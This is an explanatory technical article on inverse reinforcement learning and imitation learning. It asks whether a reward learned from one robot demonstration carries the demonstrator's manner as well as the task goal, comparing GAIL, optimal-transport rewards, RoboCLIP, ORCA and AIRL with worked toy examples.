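# Does a reward learned from one expert demonstration transfer the demonstrator's manner as well as the goal?

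## What the question asks: rewards, demonstrations, goal and manner

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward from recorded behaviour. A reward is a function that gives a numerical score to what an agent does, and engineers can train a robot or a simulated character to score as highly as possible. They use this approach because showing a task is often easier than writing a formula for it. But a recording also contains the way one demonstrator carried out the task on one occasion, and researchers disagree about whether the inferred reward reflects that manner as well as the goal.

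In *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), for example, a robot arm has to learn to open a sliding kitchen cabinet from a single video of a simulated arm doing it, with no other instruction. In the video, the gripper, which is the arm's hand, moves in a wide circular arc and swipes the door aside.

In the cabinet example, a *state* is the situation at one instant, meaning the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the door. An *action* is what the arm does next, such as sending a command to its motors. A *policy* is the rule, which may involve chance, that an agent uses to pick an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions, and a *demonstration* is one recorded trajectory of someone or something performing the task. Sometimes the demonstration is only a video, which shows the movement but not the motor commands behind it. The reward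 could simply be one point for every moment the door is open. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which the arm tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that led to reward.

### Copying the actions or inferring a reward

The quickest way to use a demonstration is to copy it. In *behavioural cloning*, the learner treats the recording as a list of examples, each pairing a state with the action the demonstrator took there, and adjusts its policy until those actions become highly probable in those states. It uses no reward. The learner reproduces the arc because it copies every action along it, and it would copy a hesitation or a bump against the frame in the same way.

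*Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls policies of this kind "very fragile". One wrong action takes the learner into a state that the recording does not contain, where it has no example to follow, so its next action is likely to be worse. Having many demonstrations eases the problem, but a single one covers only a narrow sequence of states. Cloning also needs the demonstrator's actions, so video alone is not enough unless the learner can infer them.

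In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour would make sense, then trains a policy on that reward. Most algorithms alternate between these two steps until the reward and the policy stop changing much. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare this method with cloning, using the example of a drive across a city. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a certain junction and can fail at junctions the expert never visited. A learner that infers a reward may instead learn that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and it can look for such roads anywhere.

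Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the problem as that of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In symbols, the learner wants a reward R such that

E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … | demonstrator ] ≥ E[ the same sum | π ] for every policy π.

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, E is the average over chance outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The condition means that no other policy would have earned more than the demonstrator's. Many rewards meet it, including one that is zero everywhere, so every working method needs another rule for choosing among them.

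The main argument for the extra work of inferring a reward is that the reward can be reused. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that a reward passes from one agent to another more easily than a policy does, because even a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless while the reward still applies. The evidence for this is decent, but the advantage depends on the task. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in a survey with the same title, report a comparison by Piot and colleagues in which inferring a reward beat direct copying when the reward was simple or when the physics of the environment changed. When the reward was complicated and the environment stayed the same, inferring the reward only added error.

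Adams and colleagues also repeat the common claim that the reward function is the most succinct description of a task. If that were literally true of learned rewards, the reward in the cabinet case would leave out the arc, because the arc is not part of opening a door. Whether it is true depends on how the learner chooses its reward.

### Feature matching and the maximum-entropy model

Many classic methods describe behaviour through *features*, which are measured properties such as the height of the gripper or the position of the door. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and learning the reward means finding the weights.

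Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. The algorithm relies on *feature matching*, which compares the learner's and the demonstrator's totals for each feature over a whole performance. If those totals are the same on average, and the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, then the learner's policy earns the same average reward as the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are.

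To get this guarantee, the learner has to match every feature, because it does not know which ones the demonstrator cared about. If one feature measures the width of the swing's arc, the learner must swing as wide, on average, as the demonstrator did.

Many different policies can still match the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice by taking, among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's totals, the most random one. That distribution adds no preference beyond what the features require. When actions have predictable results, it has a compact form:

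P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

In this formula, τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its total reward, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The demonstrator in this model is good but not perfect. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that a closely related version, for environments where chance affects the outcome of an action, can treat a poor action as a random mistake rather than requiring a reward that justifies it.

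The learner fits the weights by comparing the feature totals in the demonstrations with those expected under the current model, then adjusting each weight in proportion to the difference for its feature. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) states the rule in the same form eighteen years later.

An invented toy version of the cabinet example shows the consequence. Suppose the learner measures only two yes-or-no features, whether the door ends up open and whether the gripper swung wide, and there is one trajectory for each of the four combinations. With both weights at zero, all four trajectories are equally likely, so the model gives each feature a probability of 0.5. The single demonstration has both features, so the gap between the demonstration and the model is 0.5 for each. Both weights therefore rise by the same amount, and they stay equal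 at every later step. When each weight reaches 2, the model gives each feature a probability of 0.88. The weights keep rising indefinitely unless the learner penalises large weights.

In a real kitchen the two weights would differ, because random arm movements seldom open a door. That difference would reflect how rare each feature is among the possible movements, not what the demonstrator intended. If the learner does not measure the swing, the reward cannot depend on it, and a straight reach scores the same as a wide one. Whether the manner transfers as well as the goal therefore depends largely on the choice of features, which an engineer usually makes before the learner sees any demonstration.

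### Telling goal from manner

The *goal* is the outcome that makes a performance count as a success. The *manner*, which many papers call style, is every feature that could change without making the performance fail. The distinction is clear for the cabinet because Sontakke and colleagues measured success by a score that rises as the door nears its target position and does not depend on the gripper's position. By that measure, the arc, the speed and the grip are all manner.

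Carrying a full cup of coffee across a room is a harder case, because keeping the cup level can belong to either the manner or the goal. If success means that the cup arrives full, avoiding a tilt large enough to spill the coffee is part of the goal, while a tilt of two degrees is still only manner. If success means only that the cup arrives, even spilling is manner. The test therefore gives a definite answer only after someone has defined success and how much deviation it allows, and a recording of one careful walk does not include that definition. Gammelli and colleagues make the more general point that demonstrations contain a great deal that is irrelevant to the task, and that choosing what to imitate is a central difficulty of the field.

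Ziebart and colleagues' taxi study is a rare case where goal and manner can be clearly separated. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh and fixed each trip's destination in advance, as a state where penalties stop accruing. The reward had weights for 22 measured quantities, such as miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. The most likely routes under the learned reward shared about 79 per cent of their distance with the routes drivers took, against 72 per cent for a model in which everyone takes the quickest way. If reaching the address counts as success, the learned weights could only describe manner, because the destination was given. Inverse reinforcement learning can evidently capture manner, but here it did so from roughly 1,850 training trips pooled across drivers, far more than one demonstration.

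An engineer would also want to treat manner differently depending on its source. The first source is preference. A demonstrator may swing wide to keep clear of a pot on the counter, much as a taxi driver trades time against stress and fuel. Such a preference arguably belongs in the reward, even though the door would open without it.

Manner can also come from habit or error. The person steering the arm may always move like that, or may have misjudged the distance and corrected halfway. The robot would lose nothing by dropping either. The maximum-entropy model treats some error as random scatter around good behaviour. Habit fits this model less well, because it shifts the movement the same way every time. If the features capture a habit, the model will treat it as a preference, and more recordings of the same person will only reinforce this.

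The demonstrator's body can also affect its manner. An arm with a stiff elbow may be unable to reach the handle in a straight line. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a robot with a low speed limit that cannot copy a fast one. The converse matters just as much here, because a slow demonstration may reflect only slow motors. They add that even two robots of the same make can respond differently to the same command because of a mechanical fault, a falling battery charge or a change in surface friction. A movement that suits one robot may therefore not suit another of the same make.

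### What would count as transfer

"Transfer" can mean several things, and claims about it are hard to compare without knowing which is meant. In the narrowest sense, the demonstrator's manner transfers when the reward scores it higher than other ways of reaching the same goal. If the demonstrator opened a door with a wide arc, for example, a performance that does the same would score higher than one that opens it with a straight reach. Anyone can check this by scoring the two performances, without training a robot.

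Whether the trained policy shows the demonstrator's manner is a separate question from whether the reward captures it. In the cabinet experiment, the arm that learned from the video also swung wide. We would usually expect the policy to follow the reward, but the two can differ in either direction. Trial-and-error training may never find the movement that the reward scores higher. Or the policy may swing wide even though the reward is the same either way, because the arm's joints make the arc the easiest path or because training happened to find it first. Seeing the arc in the trained robot is therefore good evidence about the policy but weaker evidence about the reward.

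The most demanding sense is that the manner *persists in a new scene or a new body*, such as with the handle on the other side or with a longer arm. A cloned policy might reproduce the arc in the original kitchen but fail both to trace it and to open the door once somebody moves the cabinet. A reward for the arc would still apply wherever an arm can trace one. Adams and colleagues consider the strength of a learned reward to be that it does not depend on the environment's dynamics, meaning how actions change states. This applies to everything the reward contains, so if the original arm swung wide only because its elbow was stiff, a new arm with a flexible elbow would learn to swing wide too.

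Four views recur in the research. The first is that manner transfers with the goal, because a reward for resembling the demonstration depends on how the robot moves as well as on the result. The second is that a learned reward can transfer the goal alone, provided the method excludes what is peculiar to the demonstrator. The third, more sceptical view is that one demonstration isn't enough to separate goal from manner, since rewards that favour different ways of moving can explain the same recording equally well. The fourth is that manner should have its own reward, learned alongside the task reward, so that an engineer can decide how much weight the robot should give it.

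## The view that manner comes with the goal: rewards that score similarity to the demonstration

Some methods train the agent with a *similarity reward*, a function that scores how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the recording, without trying to infer what the demonstrator wanted. The argument that manner then comes with the goal is that a perfect copy earns the highest score, and a perfect copy of the cabinet video includes the wide arc as well as the open door. The reward doesn't mark the open door as the purpose, so the agent learns both the arc and the door opening simply because they are in the recording.

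In practice, a similarity reward transfers the manner along with the goal only if its measure of similarity registers the manner and training brings the agent close to matching the demonstration. An agent that gets only part of the way may reproduce the arc without opening the door, or the reverse, depending on which the measure weights more.

### Telling the agent apart from the expert

Classic feature matching reproduces only what an engineer chose to measure. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, removed that limit by letting the reward be any function of state and action, which in effect makes each state-action pair its own feature. They then worked out what policy results.

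Their answer uses the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in state s at step t. Suppose a learner infers a reward by the maximum-causal-entropy method, with no penalty on complicated rewards, and then trains on that reward. Ho and Ermon proved that the learner's occupancy measure exactly matches the expert's. Only one policy has any given occupancy measure, so the learner ends up with the expert's policy. An arm that learned this way would move in the same manner as the expert.

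The proof assumes that the learner knows the expert's occupancy measure in full. One recording covers only a thin line of states, and exact matching would bar the agent from every state that the recording happens to miss. Ho and Ermon therefore proposed a softer method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two neural networks against each other. One is the agent's policy. The other, the *discriminator*, takes in a state and an action and outputs a number D between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the agent and not from the expert. Training looks for the balance point of

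min over π, max over D: E_agent[log D(s,a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

where H(π) is the randomness of the policy's actions and λ sets how much that randomness counts. Updates to the discriminator raise the expression by separating the two sources better. Updates to the policy lower it, which amounts to collecting a reward of −log D(s,a).

For any given policy, the best discriminator outputs D = ρ_agent / (ρ_agent + ρ_expert). Suppose the agent reaches straight for the handle, and its gripper passes through some point on that line nine times as often as the expert's does. At that point, D is 0.9 and the reward is about 0.1. At a point on the expert's arc that the expert's gripper passes through nine times as often as the agent's, D is 0.1 and the reward is about 2.3. The agent gets more reward by moving onto the arc, whether or not the arc helps with the door.

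Under the same formula, once the agent's behaviour matches the expert's, D is 0.5 at every point the two visit, so the reward is 0.69 at all of them. The formula doesn't define a reward at points that neither visits. In the ideal case, then, the arc is in the finished policy but not in the finished reward, and an engineer who moved that reward to a different arm would transfer neither the arc nor the goal of opening the door.

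Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, the hardest of which was making a humanoid walk, with experts they had trained on each task's true cost. Measured by the task's own score, GAIL's agents almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, and on the humanoid they equalled it. Two humanoids can score equally well with different gaits, so these results are good evidence about the goal but hardly any about manner.

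A discriminator can also use differences that have nothing to do with movement. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations for each task. When they changed the colour of the expert's gripper from light to dark, GAIL agents got worse at lifting a block. Adding two extra blocks to the table also hurt performance. They argue that as an agent improves, its images come to match the expert's in everything relevant to the task, so the discriminator has only irrelevant differences left to use.

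Those remaining differences would include a habitual arc in the demonstrator's movement, which supports the view that manner transfers. They would also include a scratch on the gripper, which the agent can do nothing about. Żołna and colleagues measured the loss of task success rather than copied movement. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes a similar danger, that a policy trained on accidental features may settle in states that correspond to no meaningful behaviour.

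### Matching frames by optimal transport

A discriminator needs retraining throughout, because the agent keeps changing. Optimal-transport rewards avoid this by comparing the agent's performance with the recording directly. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea in terms of moving earth. Each moment of the agent's performance is a pile of earth, each moment of the expert's is a hole, and the task is to fill the holes with as little carrying as possible. The further a pile has to travel, the lower the agent's reward for that moment.

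For video, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, write the reward as

rᵢ = −Σⱼ c(oᵢ, eⱼ) · μ*(i,j)

where oᵢ is the agent's i-th frame, eⱼ is the expert's j-th frame, c is the cost of pairing them, and μ*(i,j) is the share of frame i that the cheapest overall plan assigns to frame j. Every frame carries the same total weight. To get the cost, a neural network turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images lie close together, and c measures the angle between two such lists. Haldar, Pari and colleagues (2023), in *Teach a Robot to FISH*, use the same kind of cost and state the effect plainly: maximising this reward pushes the agent towards the demonstrated trajectories.

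An invented example with four frames shows how goal and manner trade off in such a score. Each frame records the gripper's distance from the straight line to the handle and whether the door is open. The demonstration's frames are (0, shut), (2, shut), (2, shut) and (0, open). The mismatch between two paired frames is the difference in their distances, plus 1 if the door is open in only one of them.

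A perfect copy has a total reward of 0. An arm that swings wide but leaves the door shut differs from the demonstration only in the last frame, by 1, so averaging over the four frames gives it a reward of -0.25. An arm that reaches straight for the handle and opens the door is off by 2 in both middle frames, so its reward is -1. The failed copy of the arc therefore gets a higher reward than the successful straight reach. The order reverses only if the engineer weights the door more than four times as heavily as the gripper's distance. With image embeddings, nobody sets that weight directly, because it depends on how much the network's output changes when the door moves compared with when the arm moves.

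Liu and colleagues found a case of this in a simulated task where a robot arm had to learn from ten video demonstrations to pick up a basketball and drop it in a basket. The agent learned to sweep the ball out of the camera's view and then move its empty gripper along the expert's path to the basket. It sometimes lifted the ball during training, but then dropped it or failed to carry it, and lost more reward in the later frames than it had gained in the early ones. When the researchers used only the opening part of the demonstrations as the target, the agent quickly learned to grasp the ball with the same method.

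Their remedy was to make the agent copy the beginning of the demonstration before the end. They started with a low discount factor γ, so that only the next few steps mattered, and raised it according to γ = 0.2^(1/k), where k is the number of opening steps the agent can already follow. At k = 1 the factor is 0.2, and at k = 50 it is about 0.97. The method beat earlier ones on all nine tasks they tried. It recovers the goal by copying the demonstration more faithfully, so it gives the agent no incentive to drop the expert's manner.

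Dadashi and colleagues come closer than most to testing whether an agent resembles its demonstrator. Their reward compares joint states and motor commands instead of images, and they trained agents on six simulated bodies. Their humanoid learned to run from a single demonstration, of which they kept only one moment in twenty. They report an average score above 7,000. Earlier work had treated 5,000 as success, a score that corresponds to standing.

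In another test, with 11 demonstrations, they tracked the optimal-transport distance between agent and expert during training. The distance fell as the agents learned, and it ended lower than for a GAIL-style method on four of the six bodies. Because the distance covers the whole body's states and actions, some of the increased likeness has to be in manner. But a single total can't show which habits the agents copied, and the reward trains them to reduce this same distance. Rewards that train animated characters to track a motion clip use similar distances, usually with a separate task reward added.

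### RoboCLIP and the two cabinets

The claim that a demonstrator's style transfers along with the task goes back to RoboCLIP, which compares whole videos instead of single frames. Sontakke and colleagues use S3D, a network that turns a whole clip into one embedding. Other researchers had trained S3D on HowTo100M, a large collection of short clips of people doing everyday things, with text descriptions. Sontakke and colleagues did not train it further on robots.

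The procedure has few steps. The arm acts for one episode while the software saves 128 images. S3D expects 32 frames, so the software thins the episode to 32 and crops each image to 250 by 250 pixels. S3D then produces one embedding for the episode, z_agent, and one for the demonstration, z_demo. The reward is

r(t) = 0 before the last step, and r(T) = z_demo · z_agent at the last step T.

The dot is the scalar product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts the policy to increase this number over many episodes. The policy takes the true positions of the arm and the objects as input, and only the reward depends on the images.

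The argument that a perfect copy of the demonstration gets the best score holds only loosely for RoboCLIP, because its scalar product grows with the length of an embedding as well as with the agreement in direction. A video whose embedding points the same way as the demonstration's but is twice as long would score twice as high as the demonstration does against itself.

Sontakke and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in a simulated kitchen: moving a kettle, sliding a cabinet door open and opening a hinged cabinet. The robot arm learned each task from one video demonstration, without any task reward during training. The researchers also trained agents with GAIL and a related discriminator method, AIRL, giving each method one demonstration recorded as exact states, which carry more information than images. Those agents mostly failed to touch the objects at all.

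The researchers also looked at how the trained arm moved. In the sliding-door task, Slide, it copied the demonstrator's wide arc, missed the cabinet on the first swipe, readjusted, and made contact with the handle. In the hinged-door task, Hinge, the demonstrator had twirled its wrist in what the researchers call a "trick-shot". The trained arm twirled its wrist too, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. The researchers concluded that "idiosyncrasies of motion" in the demonstration generally transfer to the policy. They suggested that S3D's embeddings contain rich information about motion even when the scene looks nothing like the network's training videos.

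The place where the gripper touches the door is also part of manner, because it could change while the door still opens. In Hinge, the arm copied the twirl, a large movement, but lost the point of contact and reached the goal by another route. An embedding of a whole video could easily work this way, since a swinging arm changes many pixels over many frames, while a shift of a few centimetres at the handle changes very few.

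It is also contrary to part of what Sontakke and colleagues had hoped for. They chose S3D because its training clips vary so much in camera angle, actor, lighting and background that these differences should have little effect on its embeddings. That may well be true of who is acting, but the way the arm moved did affect the embeddings.

### How strong the evidence is

The observations cover two tasks and come from watching videos. Sontakke and colleagues give no measure of style, such as the width of the arc or the angle of the wrist, and do not comment on style for the kettle. They show the trained arm beside the demonstration, but not beside an arm that had learned from the door's position alone. Without that comparison, the arc in Slide is weak evidence about the reward. The twirl in Hinge is better evidence, because an arm would probably not twirl its wrist on the way to a cabinet unless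 something in the reward favoured it. However, they do not report how the reward scores a plain opening against a twirled one.

They trained the policy for a fixed number of steps and then kept the version that did best on the true task reward. They list this as a limitation, since nobody would have that reward in a real kitchen. This choice favours versions that open the door, so it inflates the evidence that the goal transferred, but it does little to inflate the evidence about style, because the true task reward ignores the gripper's position. If anything, the versions they discarded may have had the style without the success.

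In one ablation, a test meant to change a single part of a method, Sontakke and colleagues replaced S3D with CLIP, a network trained on single images and their captions. The resulting reward gave the arm no useful signal. They take this as a sign that information about motion matters, which is plausible, but the test changed several things at once. CLIP received only the last image of the episode, and the target was a written description instead of the demonstration video. CLIP may have failed because the reward came from a caption, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of motion.

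In another ablation, several demonstrations did worse than one. Similarity here is a scalar product, so adding up the similarities to several videos gives the similarity to the sum of their embeddings. Sontakke and colleagues suspect that this sum does not correspond to any successful performance. With this reward, combining demonstrations weakened the signal for the shared goal too, instead of only cancelling out individual habits.

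The embedding may represent the movement and the object somewhat separately. In one experiment, Sontakke and colleagues took the embedding of a video of a robot pushing a red button, subtracted the embedding of the words "red button" and added that of "green drawer". An arm trained on the edited embedding learned to close the drawer, and did better than one trained on the text alone. If the edit kept the pushing and replaced only the object, an engineer could in principle keep the manner and change the goal. But they report only the task score, so we can't tell whether the arm pushed the drawer the way the robot in the video pushed the button.

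On the project page, Sontakke and colleagues make the claim about style only for videos recorded in the same simulated kitchen, though they also trained arms from a phone video of a person opening a fridge and from stock animations of a hand. Those rewards were noisier. The arms went to the right object but often didn't finish the task, and Sontakke and colleagues do not claim that the arms moved like the person or the animated hand. RoboCLIP therefore offers no evidence that manner transfers between different bodies.

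### Keeping the order and dropping the tempo

Later work kept the similarity reward but changed how similarity is measured. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, start from the problem that optimal transport ignores the order of the frames. They construct a case in which an agent that visits the demonstrated positions in reverse earns the same reward as one that visits them in the correct order.

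Versions that respect order also have faults. Dynamic time warping, an older method for lining up two sequences, lets the agent wait at an intermediate stage with almost no penalty. A variant called TemporalOT pairs only frames from about the same relative moment, so the agent has to keep to the expert's pace. Pace is part of manner, but copying it does harm here, because if the expert paused for a long time before picking up a tool, the agent has to pause too and may run out of time.

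Huey and colleagues propose a reward called ORCA, short for ordered coverage alignment. It treats each frame of the demonstration as a small goal and estimates the probability that the agent has passed through all of them in order:

P(t,j) = exp(−λ · d(oₜ, eⱼ))

C(t,j) = max{ C(t−1,j), C(t,j−1) · P(t,j) }

reward at time t = C(t,J−1) · P(t,J)

P(t,j) is close to 1 when the agent's frame at time t looks like the expert's frame j. The distance between the two frames is d, and λ sets how sharply the score falls as d grows. C(t,j) is the coverage of the first j frames by time t. The maximum keeps a frame covered once the agent has passed through it, so a pause does not reduce coverage. Because of the multiplication, a frame that the agent missed badly lowers the coverage of everything after it. J is the last frame, and the agent collects reward at every step in which it holds that final position,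 so finishing early increases its total reward.

ORCA's score therefore ignores the expert's tempo but still depends on the expert's path. In the invented four-frame example, with λ = 1, a perfect copy earns 1 at the last step. Following the wide arc but leaving the door shut earns 0.37, more than the 0.02 earned by opening the door with a straight reach.

Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, with one video for each task. They altered the videos so that the first fifth ran at normal speed and the rest ran five to ten times faster, then repeated the tests with unaltered videos. They also had a simulated humanoid raise or lower its arms while standing. The scores measure time spent in a successful state, given as a fraction of the expert's score for Meta-World and as a raw total for the humanoid.

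| Reward | Meta-World, altered speed | Meta-World, normal speed | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCLIP | failed on every task | 0.05 | 11.9 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| ORCA alone | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| ORCA after a start on TemporalOT | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |

ORCA has a large advantage when the speeds differ and a modest one otherwise. The paper's abstract claims a 6.6-fold improvement on the humanoid over the best frame-matching method, but the comparison is with TemporalOT. Plain optimal transport did better than TemporalOT there, and ORCA's gain over it is about threefold.

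A few individual scores show that the agents did not keep the expert's tempo, a part of manner that the method drops on purpose. On a task that involves pushing a bottle with a stick, ORCA scored 1.25 from an altered video, which means its agent spent more time in the successful state than the expert did in the same number of steps. Published scores rarely give this kind of evidence about manner.

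RoboCLIP's failure in these tests raises fair doubts about its reliability, but the tests were not a replication of the kitchen experiment. Huey and colleagues trained it with a different learning algorithm, SAC, because of software problems, and used the angle between embeddings instead of the raw scalar product. With unaltered videos, it succeeded only at closing a door, where it scored 0.47 with wide variation between runs. Sontakke and colleagues also show RoboCLIP completing this Meta-World task from a video. The scores record only success, so they don't show whether the failed agents moved like the expert.

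Huey and colleagues watched some of ORCA's own failures and found that the agents still followed the general motion of the demonstration but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. The researchers suspect that their image distance responds more to the arm's overall movement than to such details. The basketball agent and the Hinge arm went wrong in much the same way, under different rewards. Similarity rewards seem to pass on the broad shape of a movement more readily than the exact contact on which success often depends.

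The dependence on the demonstrator's path also limits which agents can learn from the demonstration. Huey and colleagues acknowledge that if the video contains a position the agent can never reach, the policy will fail. An arm with a stiff elbow might be able to open the cabinet differently, but if the expert's path passes through a point the arm can't reach, ORCA's reward stays low even after the arm opens the door.

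## The view that a learned reward can carry the goal alone

A robot arm that has to retrace the demonstrator's path can't take a better one, so many researchers would like a reward that leaves the path out. Each robot could then reach the same result in its own way.

The hope that a learned reward can capture the goal without the demonstrator's manner is about as old as the field. The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell as calling the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They were contrasting it with the policy, whose actions have to suit a particular arm and kitchen.

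Their claim assumes that the learner has found the right reward, but many rewards fit the same demonstration. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell suggest choosing one that separates the demonstrator's policy as far as possible from worse policies. For the cabinet, that rule probably favors a less succinct reward that includes the wide swing, because a reward for the open door alone can't distinguish a wide swing from a straight reach.

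Researchers who want only the goal therefore limit what the reward can measure, or what form it can take, before learning starts, so that it cannot encode the demonstrator's manner. How well this works depends on what the restriction excludes.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn a reward that still works after the environment changes. Their method is AIRL, one of the two discriminator methods that Sontakke and colleagues compared with RoboCLIP. It avoids GAIL's problem, a reward that goes flat once the agent matches the expert, by building the agent's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

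D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

Here D is the probability that the pair came from the expert, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and f is the function the algorithm learns. At the end of training D is still 0.5 everywhere, but f equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, so it is not flat.

On its own, f transfers poorly as a reward because it scores each action by how likely the expert was to take it in the original environment. Fu and colleagues report several cases where an agent given this reward mimicked the expert even after a change in the environment had made the expert's behaviour unsuitable.

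They trace the problem to *reward shaping*, which means adding an extra term to a reward:

r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In this formula s′ is the next state and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The extra term gives the agent hints by rewarding it for moving to a state with a higher number and penalizing it for moving to a lower one. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this shaping never changes which policy is best, so demonstrations can't reveal whether a learned reward contains it. Shaping becomes a problem when an engineer moves the reward to another body, because the hints fit the old one.

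An invented example of a stiff arm shows how this preserves manner by accident. The arm has three states: start, the widest point of the arc, and door open, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Swinging takes the arm from the start to the widest point and then to the open door. Trying to reach straight for the door jams the elbow and leaves the arm at the start. With γ at 0.9, the three states have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the learner has used these values as Φ and stored the shaped reward for each state and action, every step of the swing scores 0, and the straight reach scores 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81, or about −0.08.

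Now an engineer installs an arm with a flexible elbow, which can open the door in one step by reaching straight for it. The straight reach is better because it is faster, but the stored reward still penalises it, so the new arm swings wide, as the old arm did because its elbow was stiff.

AIRL's remedy is to split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term g depends only on the state, and h can absorb the shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and actions have predictable results, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h is the value of each state. The engineer keeps g and discards h. The flexible arm is then rewarded for the door being open and reaches straight.

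Manner imposed by the demonstrator's body does disappear this way. The case is different if the demonstrator simply likes wide swings. Suppose the true reward also includes 0.2 for passing through the wide point. The table gives the total discounted reward that the flexible arm earns in each case.

| Reward given to the flexible arm | Wide swing | Straight reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward from the stiff arm | 0 | −0.08 |
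| State-only reward, demonstrator wanted only the door open | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| State-only reward, demonstrator also liked the arc | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The arc survives in the last row, as it should under Fu and colleagues' definition. They call a learned reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every one of a given set of dynamics. They prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and the training environment's dynamics meet a technical condition, a state-only reward that produces the right policy in that environment is disentangled for all dynamics. They also prove that no other kind of reward can be. A later method, *f-IRL* (2020), adopts the same definition and also recovers the true reward up to a constant. Both compare the learned reward with what the demonstrator was really maximising, so if that includes a preference for arcs, a method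 that dropped the arc would fail by this standard.

In AIRL, "disentangled" means that the reward is separated from the *dynamics*, not that the goal is separated from the manner. The gripper's position is part of the state, so the state-only reward g can record it. Such a reward excludes only what is missing from the state, such as how hard the motors pushed. It excludes speed only if the engineer has left velocities out of the state, and the states of simulated robots usually include them.

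Fu and colleagues tested this narrower claim. On small random problems with 16 states and four actions, they recovered the true reward. On larger control tasks, AIRL did about as well as GAIL when the training and test environments were the same, and far better when they differed. The experts were policies trained on known rewards, so these tests show little about how AIRL handles a human's habits.

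### Reducing a demonstration to one goal state

A much tighter restriction is to allow only rewards of the form "reach this state". Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, do this with a method they call CIRL. Each possible goal g has one reward:

r_g(s,a) = (1 − γ) · p(next state = g | s,a)

Learning the reward then means choosing g. If the learner infers the same g from two demonstrators who open the cabinet by different routes, the two rewards are identical.

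The last frame of a demonstration often works as the goal, but it fails when the goal is something the demonstrator passes through, such as the top of a ball's flight. Another method is to choose the state where the demonstrator spent the most time, but people don't always spend the most time on what they value most. Wantlin and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding, which doesn't mean they enjoy flights twice as much as weddings.

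CIRL instead uses the maximum-entropy model of the demonstrator and turns it round with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each goal after seeing a trajectory τ:

p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) · exp(Σₜ r_g(sₜ,aₜ)) / Z_g

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and p(g) is the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the demonstration. The sum is the reward that the demonstration would have earned if g had been the goal. Z_g adds up the exponential of that reward over all trajectories the agent could have followed, weighting each by how likely the environment makes it. Z_g is large when almost any movement earns reward for g.

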